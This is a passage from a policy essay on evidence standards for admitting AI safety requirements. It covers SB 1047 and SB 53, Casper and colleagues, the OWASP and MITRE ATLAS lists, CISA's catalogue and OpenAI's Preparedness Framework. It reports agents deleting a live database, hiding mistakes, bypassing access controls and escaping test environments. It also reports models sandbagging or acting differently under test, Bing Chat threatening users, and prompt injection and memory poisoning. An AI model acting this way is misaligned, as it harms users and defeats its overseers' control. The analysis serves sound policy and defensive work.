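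They also wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. If a search engine supplies the same dangerous instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot achieves little. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing regulation until people understand this marginal risk. For Requirement C, researchers would compare AI agents with the software that payment companies already share. The added danger might be that many agents make the same bad decision at once.

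### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, mainly those that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans. They would also have needed a way to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

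Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. The message is sometimes cited as a demand for proof of harm, but such a study could support a rule before anybody was hurt. Newsom's standard was therefore more permissive than the strict rule's requirement for an incident.

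He objected mainly to how the bill selected its targets. It covered large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and it left out smaller, specialised models that might be at least as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of using cost to measure danger, but without the cost threshold, the law would have burdened many more developers. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a California State Senate press release that the message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also rejected the charge that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

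Newsom asked three scholars to prepare advice on what to do instead. A group that included many supporters of evidence-based policy published the resulting report in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence should include historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to make systems fail, as well as observed harms. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

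The nuclear comparison shows that a prediction can be good evidence. Physicists had a well-tested theory that let them calculate the energy of a chain reaction. But Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature, so a prediction about an AI system deserves less confidence than one about a nuclear bomb.

They also found that evidence of danger had grown in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both findings came from tests, so neither would count as an incident under the strict rule, but they are the kind of evidence about AI's trajectory that Newsom had asked for.

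### The argument for requirements that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues, whose use of the Challenger disaster came up earlier, made the fullest case against waiting in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish substantive requirements, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process requirements, which govern how developers do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process requirement. Their argument has four premises:

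1. The available evidence about AI risks is biased.
2. Industries have used demands for more proof to delay regulation that was needed.
3. Process requirements help to produce the missing evidence.
4. They usually cost much less than substantive requirements.

They conclude that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive requirement, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process requirements.

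Evidence from deployment can be biased because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing Chat sometimes became hostile and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and institutional decisions behind it. Some harms are also harder to measure. Developers can easily test a model for openly prejudiced statements, but subtler associations between groups and ideas often survive the training meant to remove prejudice. Records of past failures also leave out kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

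These biases are real, but other biases exaggerate danger. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on an effective altruism forum, warns that developers can train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark. The scores then overstate what the models can do elsewhere, which would make a dangerous capability look closer than it is. By contrast, *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models did worse on a test than they could have, which would hide a danger. A group would do better to identify the bias in each piece of evidence, for example by asking what a company left out of its incident reports, because lowering its standard for all evidence can't correct for biases in both directions.

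Casper and colleagues describe how companies exaggerated scientific doubt about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change to delay regulation. They quote three calls for more evidence without naming the speakers and ask readers to guess which concern AI. One came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a scientist opposing climate action in 1990 and one from Lofgren's letter about AI. The quotes are strikingly similar, but an argument that was wrong about cigarettes may be right about AI. The historical examples all involve dangers that proved real, so they can't show how often a demand for proof prevented a bad rule.

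Tobacco is a weak case against the strict rule because evidence of harm already existed by 1965. Researchers had published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused it in men. The industry disputed this evidence, which is a reason to decide in advance whose findings count, so that an interested party can't keep the question open forever.

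The ozone layer is a better example because scientists predicted the damage before they detected it. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The second half of the strict rule might have allowed that ban, since pumps and other propellants already worked, but the first half would have blocked it.

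Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. A later note acknowledged that some authors had other affiliations, but didn't list them. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make its claim about highly committal policy any less sound.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures for producing evidence. They include registering advanced models with the government, assessing their risks, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting any procedure for shutting a model down. They argue that without such duties, companies have a reason not to write down what they know, because someone could later use a document about a danger to sue them. They cite published legal advice that warns businesses of this risk.

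The reasoning is sound when a requirement provides information that could change a decision. A duty to report incidents might show how often agents enter systems without permission, but a regulator would probably learn nothing from a required general statement about responsible AI. Calling a requirement "process" therefore doesn't settle whether it is useful.

The boundary between process and substance is also less clear than Casper and colleagues suggest. The 1938 drug law required companies only to submit evidence of safety, yet that was enough to keep thalidomide off the American market. SB 1047 mixed process and substance. Its written safety plans were a process requirement, but the duty to be able to shut a model down affected how developers could build and run it. The argument from thin evidence supports the plans more than the shutdown duty.

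One of the 15 measures may work against another. Casper and colleagues want courts to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would reward careful work. But if an AI company expects its incident reports to appear in court, its staff may describe near misses as vaguely as the law allows. Pilots report near misses to NASA largely because they can do so safely. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by letting courts see risk assessments while keeping near-miss reports confidential.

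### The cost of paperwork

Casper and colleagues discuss one process requirement, a duty to register models that cost more than a certain amount to develop. They call its downside, that some companies may do unnecessary paperwork, "practically negligible". This seems right for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, because a registration form would cost almost nothing by comparison.

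However, they reach their conclusion by comparing the cost of the paperwork with all the large-scale risks from AI. The break-even formula requires comparing that cost with only the harm that registration would avert. A register prevents harm only if somebody uses it, perhaps to decide which models to inspect. If the government has no inspectors, registration may not be worth even a small cost.

Other items on the list take much more work than filling in a form. An independent risk assessment needs outside experts, access to the model and time before release. If each of the 15 measures occupied two employees, a company with 5,000 staff would need less than 1% of them, but a start-up with 30 would have nobody left to build its product. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most burdensome work,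 including risk assessments. Those promises are good evidence that large developers can do the work, but not that smaller companies can.

A threshold can exempt small developers, but it would also miss the small but dangerous models that worried Newsom. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that under European law, even a suitable and necessary measure must not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. Each process requirement therefore needs some justification, though less than most substantive requirements do.

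Companies may also fear that what they report now will be used to justify restrictions later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. They are mostly right, but incident reports could mislead people if they don't include figures for ordinary use. A reporting duty should therefore cover how much people use a system as well as how often it fails.

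### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team under Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The team doesn't recommend how to resolve the dilemma, because governments asked for a scientific assessment rather than policy advice.

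The dilemma is worse for AI than for many other technologies. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft and put into effect. Developers also know things about their models that outsiders don't, and tests before release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards.

Rules based on computing power show how early regulation can go wrong. Some governments had reasonable evidence when they chose to regulate models according to how much computation developers used to train them. Developers then found that they could also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer while in use. A threshold based on training may therefore miss some of the models it was meant to catch.

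The forum poster objects to the whole idea and criticizes the 2025 edition of the report for using emotive language, quoting "imminent AI advancements" and "impending risk", while admitting that the evidence was limited. The 2026 edition describes the dilemma without those phrases, but the poster's deeper objection still applies to it. The poster argues that policy should rest on results that have survived scrutiny and replication, and that extraordinary claims about human extinction require extraordinary evidence.

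A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision with consequences. The critic answered that the money could instead go to causes with proven benefits. That is a good answer for a charity choosing between projects, but it helps less when a regulator must decide whether companies may release a product, since leaving the rules alone also affects people who never agreed to take the risk.

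The critic also allows an exception for emergency planning. Finland's government maintains *huoltovarmuus*, a policy of keeping society's critical functions running in an unforeseen crisis, and the critic would include hypothetical AI threats in this planning because it costs little and could matter enormously. This comes close to accepting that the evidence required for a measure should depend on its cost. A Finnish official could support a modest version of Requirement C on these grounds without believing any forecast about AI.

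### Google DeepMind's division of risks

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recommend "observe and mitigate" for most risks, but not all. Under this approach, a developer releases a technology in stages, looks for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and tightens its safeguards when it finds them. The researchers warn that premature regulation can backfire, and cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

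They reject this approach for severe harm, which they define as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal self-driving car crash wouldn't qualify, because fatal crashes already happen regularly, while human extinction clearly would. They leave society to decide where to draw the line. They say developers have to prepare for harms above that line before there is clear evidence that the danger exists.

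Shah and colleagues make an exception for severe risks that would require capabilities nobody can yet foresee, which they defer because researchers can design better safeguards once they know how a capability works. In April 2025 they chose to address models that help criminals, models that knowingly act against their developers' intentions, and AI systems that do AI research. They deferred most risks specific to superintelligence, and the risk that a model's goals change as it learns new concepts while in use.

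This differs from the strict rule because the trigger is a capability rather than an incident. A developer would begin work on safeguards when tests or research trends suggested that the capability was coming, ideally before anyone used it. The plan assumes that capabilities won't jump without a matching jump in computing power or research, and that safety research will speed up along with the rest of AI research. If either assumption is wrong, a risk may arrive before the safeguards against it are ready.

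The time needed to respond matters as much as the length of the warning. A company can change its own training methods within weeks, while an essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, suggests that a legislature might need 24 months after a dangerous capability appears. With a year's warning, Google DeepMind could therefore safely wait to address the risk, but California could not. A legislature can narrow the gap by passing the law early and having its strictest duties take effect only when the capability appears.

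Deferring work on a risk also requires someone to keep checking whether the reasons for deferring it still hold. Shah and colleagues at Google deferred work on changes in a model's goals partly because AI learned new skills from a few examples much less well than people did, and they said developers should monitor this ability. Anyone relying on their 2025 judgement today would have to test current models. Google also has a commercial interest in which risks its researchers defer work on, so outsiders should be able to see the reasons and challenge them.

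Their plan covers little of Requirement C. It leaves out harms that arise from many systems interacting because, they argue, a single developer can do little about them without new institutions. A payment network's operators would have to address those harms themselves.

### What governments and companies have adopted

Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. California thus dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, one of the bill's most substantive parts, and kept many of its procedural requirements, broadly as both Bommasani's and Casper's groups had recommended.

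SB 53 is precautionary in that it addresses disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but its main effect is to produce evidence. However, its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Broadly, an incident counts only if someone was injured or killed, a catastrophic risk materialised, or a model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased such a risk. Agents that take over a wiki or break into a statistics portal would probably not qualify, so a law meant to reveal early signs of catastrophe can leave out the most useful near misses.

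Other measures rest on different kinds of support:

| Measure | What it does | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Would have required safety plans and a means of shutdown | Precautionary |
| SB 53 | Requires published frameworks and incident reports | Evidence-producing |
| China's model registration | Gives the government information about models | Evidence-producing |
| Companies' frontier safety frameworks | Promise stronger safeguards as models become more capable | Precautionary |
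| OpenAI's tighter controls after its 2026 breaches | Limit models' access to the internet during training and tests | Incident-based |

The categories overlap. Incident reports produce evidence for later rules, while a company framework may produce evidence through the tests that trigger its safeguards.

When Casper and colleagues compared national rules in February 2025, they found that the European Union had adopted nine of their 15 measures in full and five in part. China had adopted three in full. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI. California has since added several of the others through SB 53, but a state law can't fill every gap at the national level.

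Researchers continue to ask for more transparency. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* called on policymakers to establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers. This shows that the idea has backing well beyond one paper, though it isn't independent support for Casper's earlier argument because he helped write the document. The larger disagreement now is over substantive requirements, such as a mandatory shutdown mechanism or a limit on what agents may control.

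### Earlier warnings and the incidents of 2026

Some warnings have come true. In April 2025, three months before the Replit deletion, Shah and colleagues suggested that developers train AI systems to check with the user before any important and irreversible action, which is almost the same as Requirement A. They also advised developers to treat a model like an employee who might betray them by restricting its access and keeping it in a secure environment. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems the following year.

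The strict rule might have allowed both pieces of advice to become requirements before these incidents, because Operator's confirmation step and ordinary access controls already existed. The warnings were useful, but they aren't evidence that the rule would have excluded the right requirements. The rule is weak when nobody has built a remedy for a danger.

In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described models that exploited loopholes in their objectives or behaved differently when they detected a test. They called the effects benign at the time but thought such behavior might foreshadow harm. In 2026, OpenAI published cases of agents hiding mistakes and bypassing access controls, which at least partly fit that concern. It is less clear that the agents were pursuing hidden goals of their own, since Bengio offers the simpler explanation that training had rewarded cheating.

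These incidents also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Security experts said basic security would have prevented many of them. If they are right, ordinary defences may prevent much of the harm from agents. To distinguish the two views, researchers would need to see whether good security still works as agents improve. An agent that broke into a well-protected system would be much stronger evidence for the warnings than one that got into a poorly protected system.

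A fair test of the warnings about AI would list specific predictions in advance, with dates, and count those that failed as well as those that came true. Counting only the successes would be a mistake because people have made many predictions about AI, some of them vague enough to fit almost any accident.

The most serious warnings remain untested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments, but people stopped them, so the incident did not meet this definition. There is also no publicly known case of an amateur using AI to build a biological weapon. The lack of such a case is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because several companies had added safeguards that may have prevented one.

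The same report warns that many applications depend on a few models, so one fault could spread to all of them. This danger is the reason for Requirement C. The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about the danger either way, because they mostly involved agents that misbehaved while one developer was using them.

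## Admission rules that accept other kinds of evidence

Under both Newsom's trajectory analysis and Google DeepMind's capability triggers, evidence other than an accident could justify a rule, but neither specifies how much evidence is enough. Several organisations have had to decide this for their own lists. Most of their admission rules accept some evidence that the strict rule would exclude, though one of the most successful rules is stricter.

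### Grading the evidence

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In September 2025 it began to label each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three labels:

- *feasible*: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting;
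- *demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system;
- *realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

One technique MITRE added that month is memory poisoning, or planting false content in an agent's memory that it will rely on in later sessions. The technique would count as "feasible" if academics had used it on an experimental agent, "demonstrated" if testers had used it on a realistic copy of a bank's agent, and "realized" if criminals had used it on the bank's actual agent.

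Of the three ATLAS labels, only "realized" corresponds to incident evidence. ATLAS distinguishes between the other two, but the strict rule does not. If nobody had built a defence, the rule would reject a requirement based on a successful attack on a realistic system, just as it would reject one based on a classroom experiment.

Outsiders can submit techniques, and MITRE publishes updates every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. MITRE can list a technique based on research alone because a listing doesn't oblige anyone to act. A group writing binding requirements would have to decide what developers must do about the techniques under each label. It might require tests for feasible attacks, recommend defences against demonstrated ones, and require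 defences against realized ones.

Applying that scheme mechanically would be a mistake because the labels measure evidence, not harm. A realized attack may have wasted an hour of its victim's time, while a feasible one could stop a country's payments. The labels also cover only attacks, so a group would need to extend the definitions to accidents, such as the Replit agent's deletion of a live database. Finally, the labels grade threats but not remedies, which the group could grade using the maturity stages that standards bodies use.

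### Reserving places for judgement

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. For the 2025 edition, companies that test software gave OWASP their results for more than 2.8 million applications. These results show how common each kind of flaw is, whether or not anyone has exploited it. OWASP combines them with scores for how easily attackers can exploit each kind of flaw and how much damage results.

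Data determine only eight of the ten categories in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). Practitioners choose the other two in a survey, which 221 people answered for that edition, according to the technology company Kapernikov. OWASP explains that test data reflect the past, because researchers have to discover a new weakness, work out how to test for it and build the test into automatic tools, which may take years. It adds that some important weaknesses may never be testable at scale.

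Practitioners used the survey to keep security logging and alerting failures on the list. OWASP expects this category always to be underrepresented in the data. Practitioners also voted overwhelmingly for software supply chain failures, such as a compromised component that many programs share. These failures had the fewest occurrences of any category in the data but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. A list based on frequency alone would have left them out, for much the same reason that incident counts miss rare disasters.

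The fixed length of OWASP's list also protects it against bloat. Supporters of a new category have to argue that it matters more than an existing one, whereas a group with no length limit can accept both. But the limits of ten categories in total and two chosen by practitioners are arbitrary. In a year with five serious risks that tests can't detect, three would have to wait, and in a year with none, practitioners would still fill both places.

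A safety group could copy this by reserving, say, a fifth of its requirements for proposals without deployment evidence. It would need to choose the voters carefully. Web developers can draw on the many kinds of attack they see in their daily work, but nobody has comparable experience of a payment network full of agents. People voting on Requirement C would mostly be giving opinions about a forecast.

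### Weighing votes against incidents

OWASP has a separate list of risks for applications built on language models. When OWASP first published it, the risks were theoretical and practitioners ranked them by judgement alone. For the August 2026 edition, the project's leaders checked the practitioners' vote against a record of real failures. They collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort the incident text into categories. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reported that 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail to sort.

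The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The leaders said that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but that a large gap between the two should be able to move a risk up or down the ranking.

Bias is probably a more serious problem than random noise in a record of this size. If a category accounts for a tenth of 6,639 independent incidents, chance alone would rarely move its share by more than about 0.7 percentage points. But some failures reach public databases much more often than others, and more records of the same kind wouldn't correct that. A discount is reasonable, although OWASP's explanation doesn't show why it should be a quarter rather than a tenth or a half.

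The vote and the incident record differed most on two risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, and it stayed first, though it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, or false output that a person or program acts on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. It finished seventh, up from ninth the year before. The vote and the incident record largely matched on excessive agency, which is giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. It rose from sixth to third.

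Misinformation shows the risk of relying on votes alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests that practitioners were still picturing a chatbot that misleads its user, although models' answers now also trigger actions in other software. The incident record may exaggerate the problem because people can easily recognise and report a false answer.

A group that copied OWASP's weights would also have to choose whether to average ranks or scores. Suppose one risk comes first in the vote and eleventh by incidents, while another comes second in both. Averaging the ranks gives the first risk 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11) and the other 2, so the other ranks higher. If the group averaged scores instead, a large enough lead in the vote could reverse that result. The group should choose the formula before anyone votes, and publish the two rankings next to the combined one so that readers can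 see where they differ.

### Testing the defence effect

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which teams fight these attacks hard and so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). That may be right, but if a group accepts this explanation without testing it, no incident record could ever count against a risk. The group would take many incidents as evidence that the danger is real and few as evidence that the defences work.

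There are at least three other explanations. Attackers may seldom try prompt injection. Their attacks may succeed without anyone noticing. Or the databases may list attacks by their result, so that tricking an agent into revealing customer records is recorded as a disclosure of sensitive information.

The last explanation is the easiest to check. Researchers could take a random sample of the incidents filed under other headings and check whether hidden instructions helped cause them. If many did, prompt injection would belong much higher in the incident ranking, and OWASP would hardly need the defence effect to justify its own ranking.

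Researchers could separate the others by running decoy agents that do ordinary tasks on the open web with false data. Half the agents would have the usual defences and half would have none.

| Undefended decoys | Defended decoys | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often hijacked | Rarely hijacked | Defences keep the count low |
| Rarely hijacked | Rarely hijacked | Attacks are uncommon |
| Often hijacked | Often hijacked | Attacks succeed but don't reach the databases |

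If 500 undefended decoys ran for a month and nobody hijacked any of them, the rule of three would put the monthly hijacking rate below 0.6%. The experiment would still miss attackers who choose their victims carefully, since a decoy has nothing worth stealing. Companies could provide some of the missing evidence by reporting how many attacks their defences block, although a blocked attempt might have failed anyway.

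The test would also have to distinguish fooling a model from causing harm. OWASP's leaders advise developers to assume that attackers will fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't break anything important. In such systems, prompt injection could succeed every day and still cause few incidents. That pattern would support requirements to limit what an agent can access more than requirements that it resist every hidden instruction.

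### An incident-only list that works

Federal civilian agencies in the US use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to decide which software flaws to repair first. CISA adds a flaw only if it has an identifier in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, if reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and if there is a clear remedy, usually an update from the software's maker. A published demonstration of an attack isn't enough. CISA's rule is stricter than the strict rule because it requires a remedy as well as an incident.

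The remedy condition has mattered in practice. In 2022 CISA added a flaw to its catalog, then removed it after finding that the repair would stop many agencies' systems from verifying users' certificates. It later restored the entry, according to a CISA alert reproduced by Vulners, a vulnerability database. The flaw was just as dangerous while it was off the list, but ordering agencies to fix it immediately would have done damage too.

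The incident condition keeps most known vulnerabilities off the list. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* counts about 39,000 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025, of which 182, or roughly 1 in 210, were in CISA's catalogue by January 2026. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive behind the catalogue, cites a study that found attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. An agency that repaired every known flaw would therefore fix at least 25 for each one that attackers had used.

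Even here, an agency that waits for evidence of exploitation can lose time it could have used to prevent attacks. Attackers used 42% of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. For the 58% not used on the day of disclosure, an agency had at least some time to install an available repair before the first attack.

CISA can accept this drawback for two reasons. First, the same software runs in thousands of organisations, so an attack on one can alert the rest. By contrast, a country may have only one main payment network, and its first collapse would affect everybody. Second, the catalogue only sets priorities among known flaws. The thousands of vulnerabilities it leaves out remain in the CVE list, software makers still publish updates for them, and agencies can still repair them. Under the strict rule, there is no such list for rejected requirements unless the group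 creates one.

The US government also does not rely on incidents alone. In June 2026, CISA ordered agencies to set repair deadlines by risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). CISA (2026) names evidence of exploitation as one factor and exposure, roughly how easily attackers can reach a system, as another. The catalogue continues alongside the new directive.

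### Criteria that look ahead

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an admission rule that doesn't mention incidents at all. The version of April 2025 says that the company will track a risk, testing its models for it and preparing safeguards, if the risk meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable way for the AI capability to lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests can follow the capability closely.
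3. *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. *Net new*: people could not do the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

The fourth criterion is a test of marginal risk. The fifth leaves slower, correctable harms to trial and error. Three categories qualified in that version: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches a "High" level in one of them needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches a "Critical" level also needs them during development.

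Requiring a risk to be measurable gives OpenAI a clear trigger for action, but it can exclude a danger because nobody understands it well enough to test for it. In its framework, OpenAI therefore puts some risks, including models that undermine their own safeguards, in a group for further research. This group resembles the longer list behind CISA's catalogue, except that being in it leads to study rather than to an available repair.

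OpenAI also decides for itself how the framework applies to its models. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders can't add a risk to the list. The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act gives a similar decision to a public body, the European Commission. The Act sets requirements for AI systems used for any purpose on a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The Commission may add a use to the list if the use falls within an area the Act already names, such as employment or critical infrastructure, and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block an addition.

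The Commission considers eleven factors when it judges the risk. One is whether the use has already caused harm or raised significant concerns about likely harm, as shown, for example, by reports or documented allegations to national authorities. Neither past harm nor documented concern is required. Other factors include how independently the system acts, how many people it could affect, how easily people could reverse its results, its benefits, and whether other laws already deal with the problem.

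The eleven factors are sensible, but they have no weights. Two officials could consider all of them honestly and reach opposite conclusions, and a company that disagreed with a decision would find it hard to show a mistake. Comparing a proposed use with those already listed constrains the Commission somewhat, but one poorly chosen entry would make the next easier to justify.

The Commission can also remove a use from the list, but only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not reduce overall protection. Most safety specifications have no formal procedure for removing items.

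### Deriving requirements from the design

All of these rules wait for somebody to suggest a risk. Engineers can instead search a system's design for ways it could cause harm, before anyone builds it. Nancy Leveson, one of the researchers who tested whether separately written programs fail independently, developed a widely used method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

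1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions, or hazards, that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive.
3. For each action, ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each of these unsafe cases could come about, and write requirements to prevent it.

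For a payment network, the loss is that people can't pay for what they need. One control action is the operator's power to suspend every agent built on a given model. The third step then produces requirements quite quickly:

| Unsafe case | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The operator doesn't suspend agents that are sending faulty payments | The operator can tell which model each agent uses |
| The operator suspends healthy agents by mistake | Customers have another way to make essential payments |
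| The suspension comes too late | Monitoring detects a shared fault within a stated time |
| The operator lifts the suspension too soon | Agents pass a test before they return |

These are much more specific than Requirement C, which requires only that the network keep running. The analysis also shows that two of them would be useful in other emergencies. A second way to pay would help in any outage, and knowing which model each agent uses would help investigators after a fraud.

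Hazard analysis shows that a failure follows from the system's structure, which is stronger evidence than showing that somebody can imagine the failure. It doesn't show how often the failure will happen. Analysts can also miss whatever their diagram leaves out. If nobody knows that two apparently different models come from the same supplier, the diagram will show two independent groups of agents instead of one.

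The method is also so thorough that it produces too many proposed requirements. A network with 30 control actions and four questions about each has 120 cases to examine, and many will lead to a proposal. A group that admitted all of them would soon have a very long document. STPA is better at generating and sharpening proposals than at choosing between them. To choose, the group could use a break-even calculation or a cost test like the nuclear backfit rule.

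### Expiry dates

When evidence is thin, a group can admit a requirement provisionally, so that it lapses on a set date unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Supporters then have to make the case for keeping the requirement, whereas normally somebody has to make the case for removing a useless one, and few people want that job.

International trade law has used a version of this idea since 1995. Members of the World Trade Organization must normally base their food-safety and plant-health measures on science. If the science is insufficient, a country may adopt a measure provisionally, but it must look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan lost a case under this rule in 1999. It had required exporters to prove separately for each variety of certain fruits that their treatment killed the codling moth, a pest. The WTO's appeal judges found that Japan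 had not looked for evidence on whether the varieties differed, or reviewed its requirement within a reasonable time.

An expiry date is less effective without a duty to gather evidence. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Some of the 14 may have been worth keeping. But legislators who let a power expire could be blamed for the next attack, much as a manager who abolishes a form could be blamed for a later problem.

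When a group admits a provisional requirement, it should therefore write down who will collect the evidence and what result would justify renewal. If the requirement is meant to prevent a rare disaster, renewal usually shouldn't depend on an incident. Suppose the annual risk of a collapse is 1 in 1,500, the break-even figure for the payment limit. The chance of a collapse within three years is then about 0.2%, so if only a collapse could renew the limit, the group would almost certainly drop a requirement that was worth its cost. If the limit works, it also makes a collapse, and therefore its own renewal, less likely. It would be better to base renewal on results from a test network and the share of payments that agents carry.

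The group learns little from a three-year provisional requirement if agents carry almost no traffic for the first two years. Companies may also refuse to invest in equipment for a requirement that could soon disappear, so provisional status suits a software limit or a reporting duty better than a requirement to build a duplicate network.

### Mandatory and advisory tiers

A group can also divide its specification into a mandatory tier and an advisory one, with a different admission rule for each. CISA's catalogue and the CVE list already work somewhat like this. Mandatory items might need deployment evidence, while a plausible mechanism or a demonstration on a realistic system would be enough for advisory ones. The group could then move items between tiers as the evidence for them strengthened or weakened.

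The advisory tier keeps a proposal visible and gives willing companies a text to build from, which may produce the missing implementation. It does little when much of a safeguard's benefit goes to companies that didn't pay for it, as with Requirement C. Advice can also become compulsory without anyone deciding that it should, for instance if large customers write it into their contracts.

Advisory items still take up space in an agent's instruction file, so developers who want two tiers should probably keep the advisory tier in a separate document that only people read.

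### The three requirements under each rule

Most of these organisations wrote their rules for other purposes, so this comparison adapts them to fit the three example requirements. It extends MITRE's labels from attacks to accidents and treats OWASP's lists as if they ranked requirements.

| Admission rule | A: confirm before irreversible deletion | B: common log format | C: payment network survives a shared-model failure |
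|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Enters | Enters | Stays out |
| MITRE's labels | Realized | No label yet | No label yet |
| Eight places from data, two from a survey | Could enter on data | Could enter through the survey | Enters only if practitioners vote for it |
| Votes 75%, incidents 25% | Ranks high | Depends on the vote | Depends on the vote |
| CISA's test (incident and remedy) | Enters | Waits | Waits |
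| OpenAI's five criteria | Stays out: the harm is too small | Stays out: a missing log does no direct harm | Probably stays out |
| Hazard analysis | Proposes it | Proposes it | Proposes more specific versions |
| Provisional admission | Not needed | Possible | Possible |

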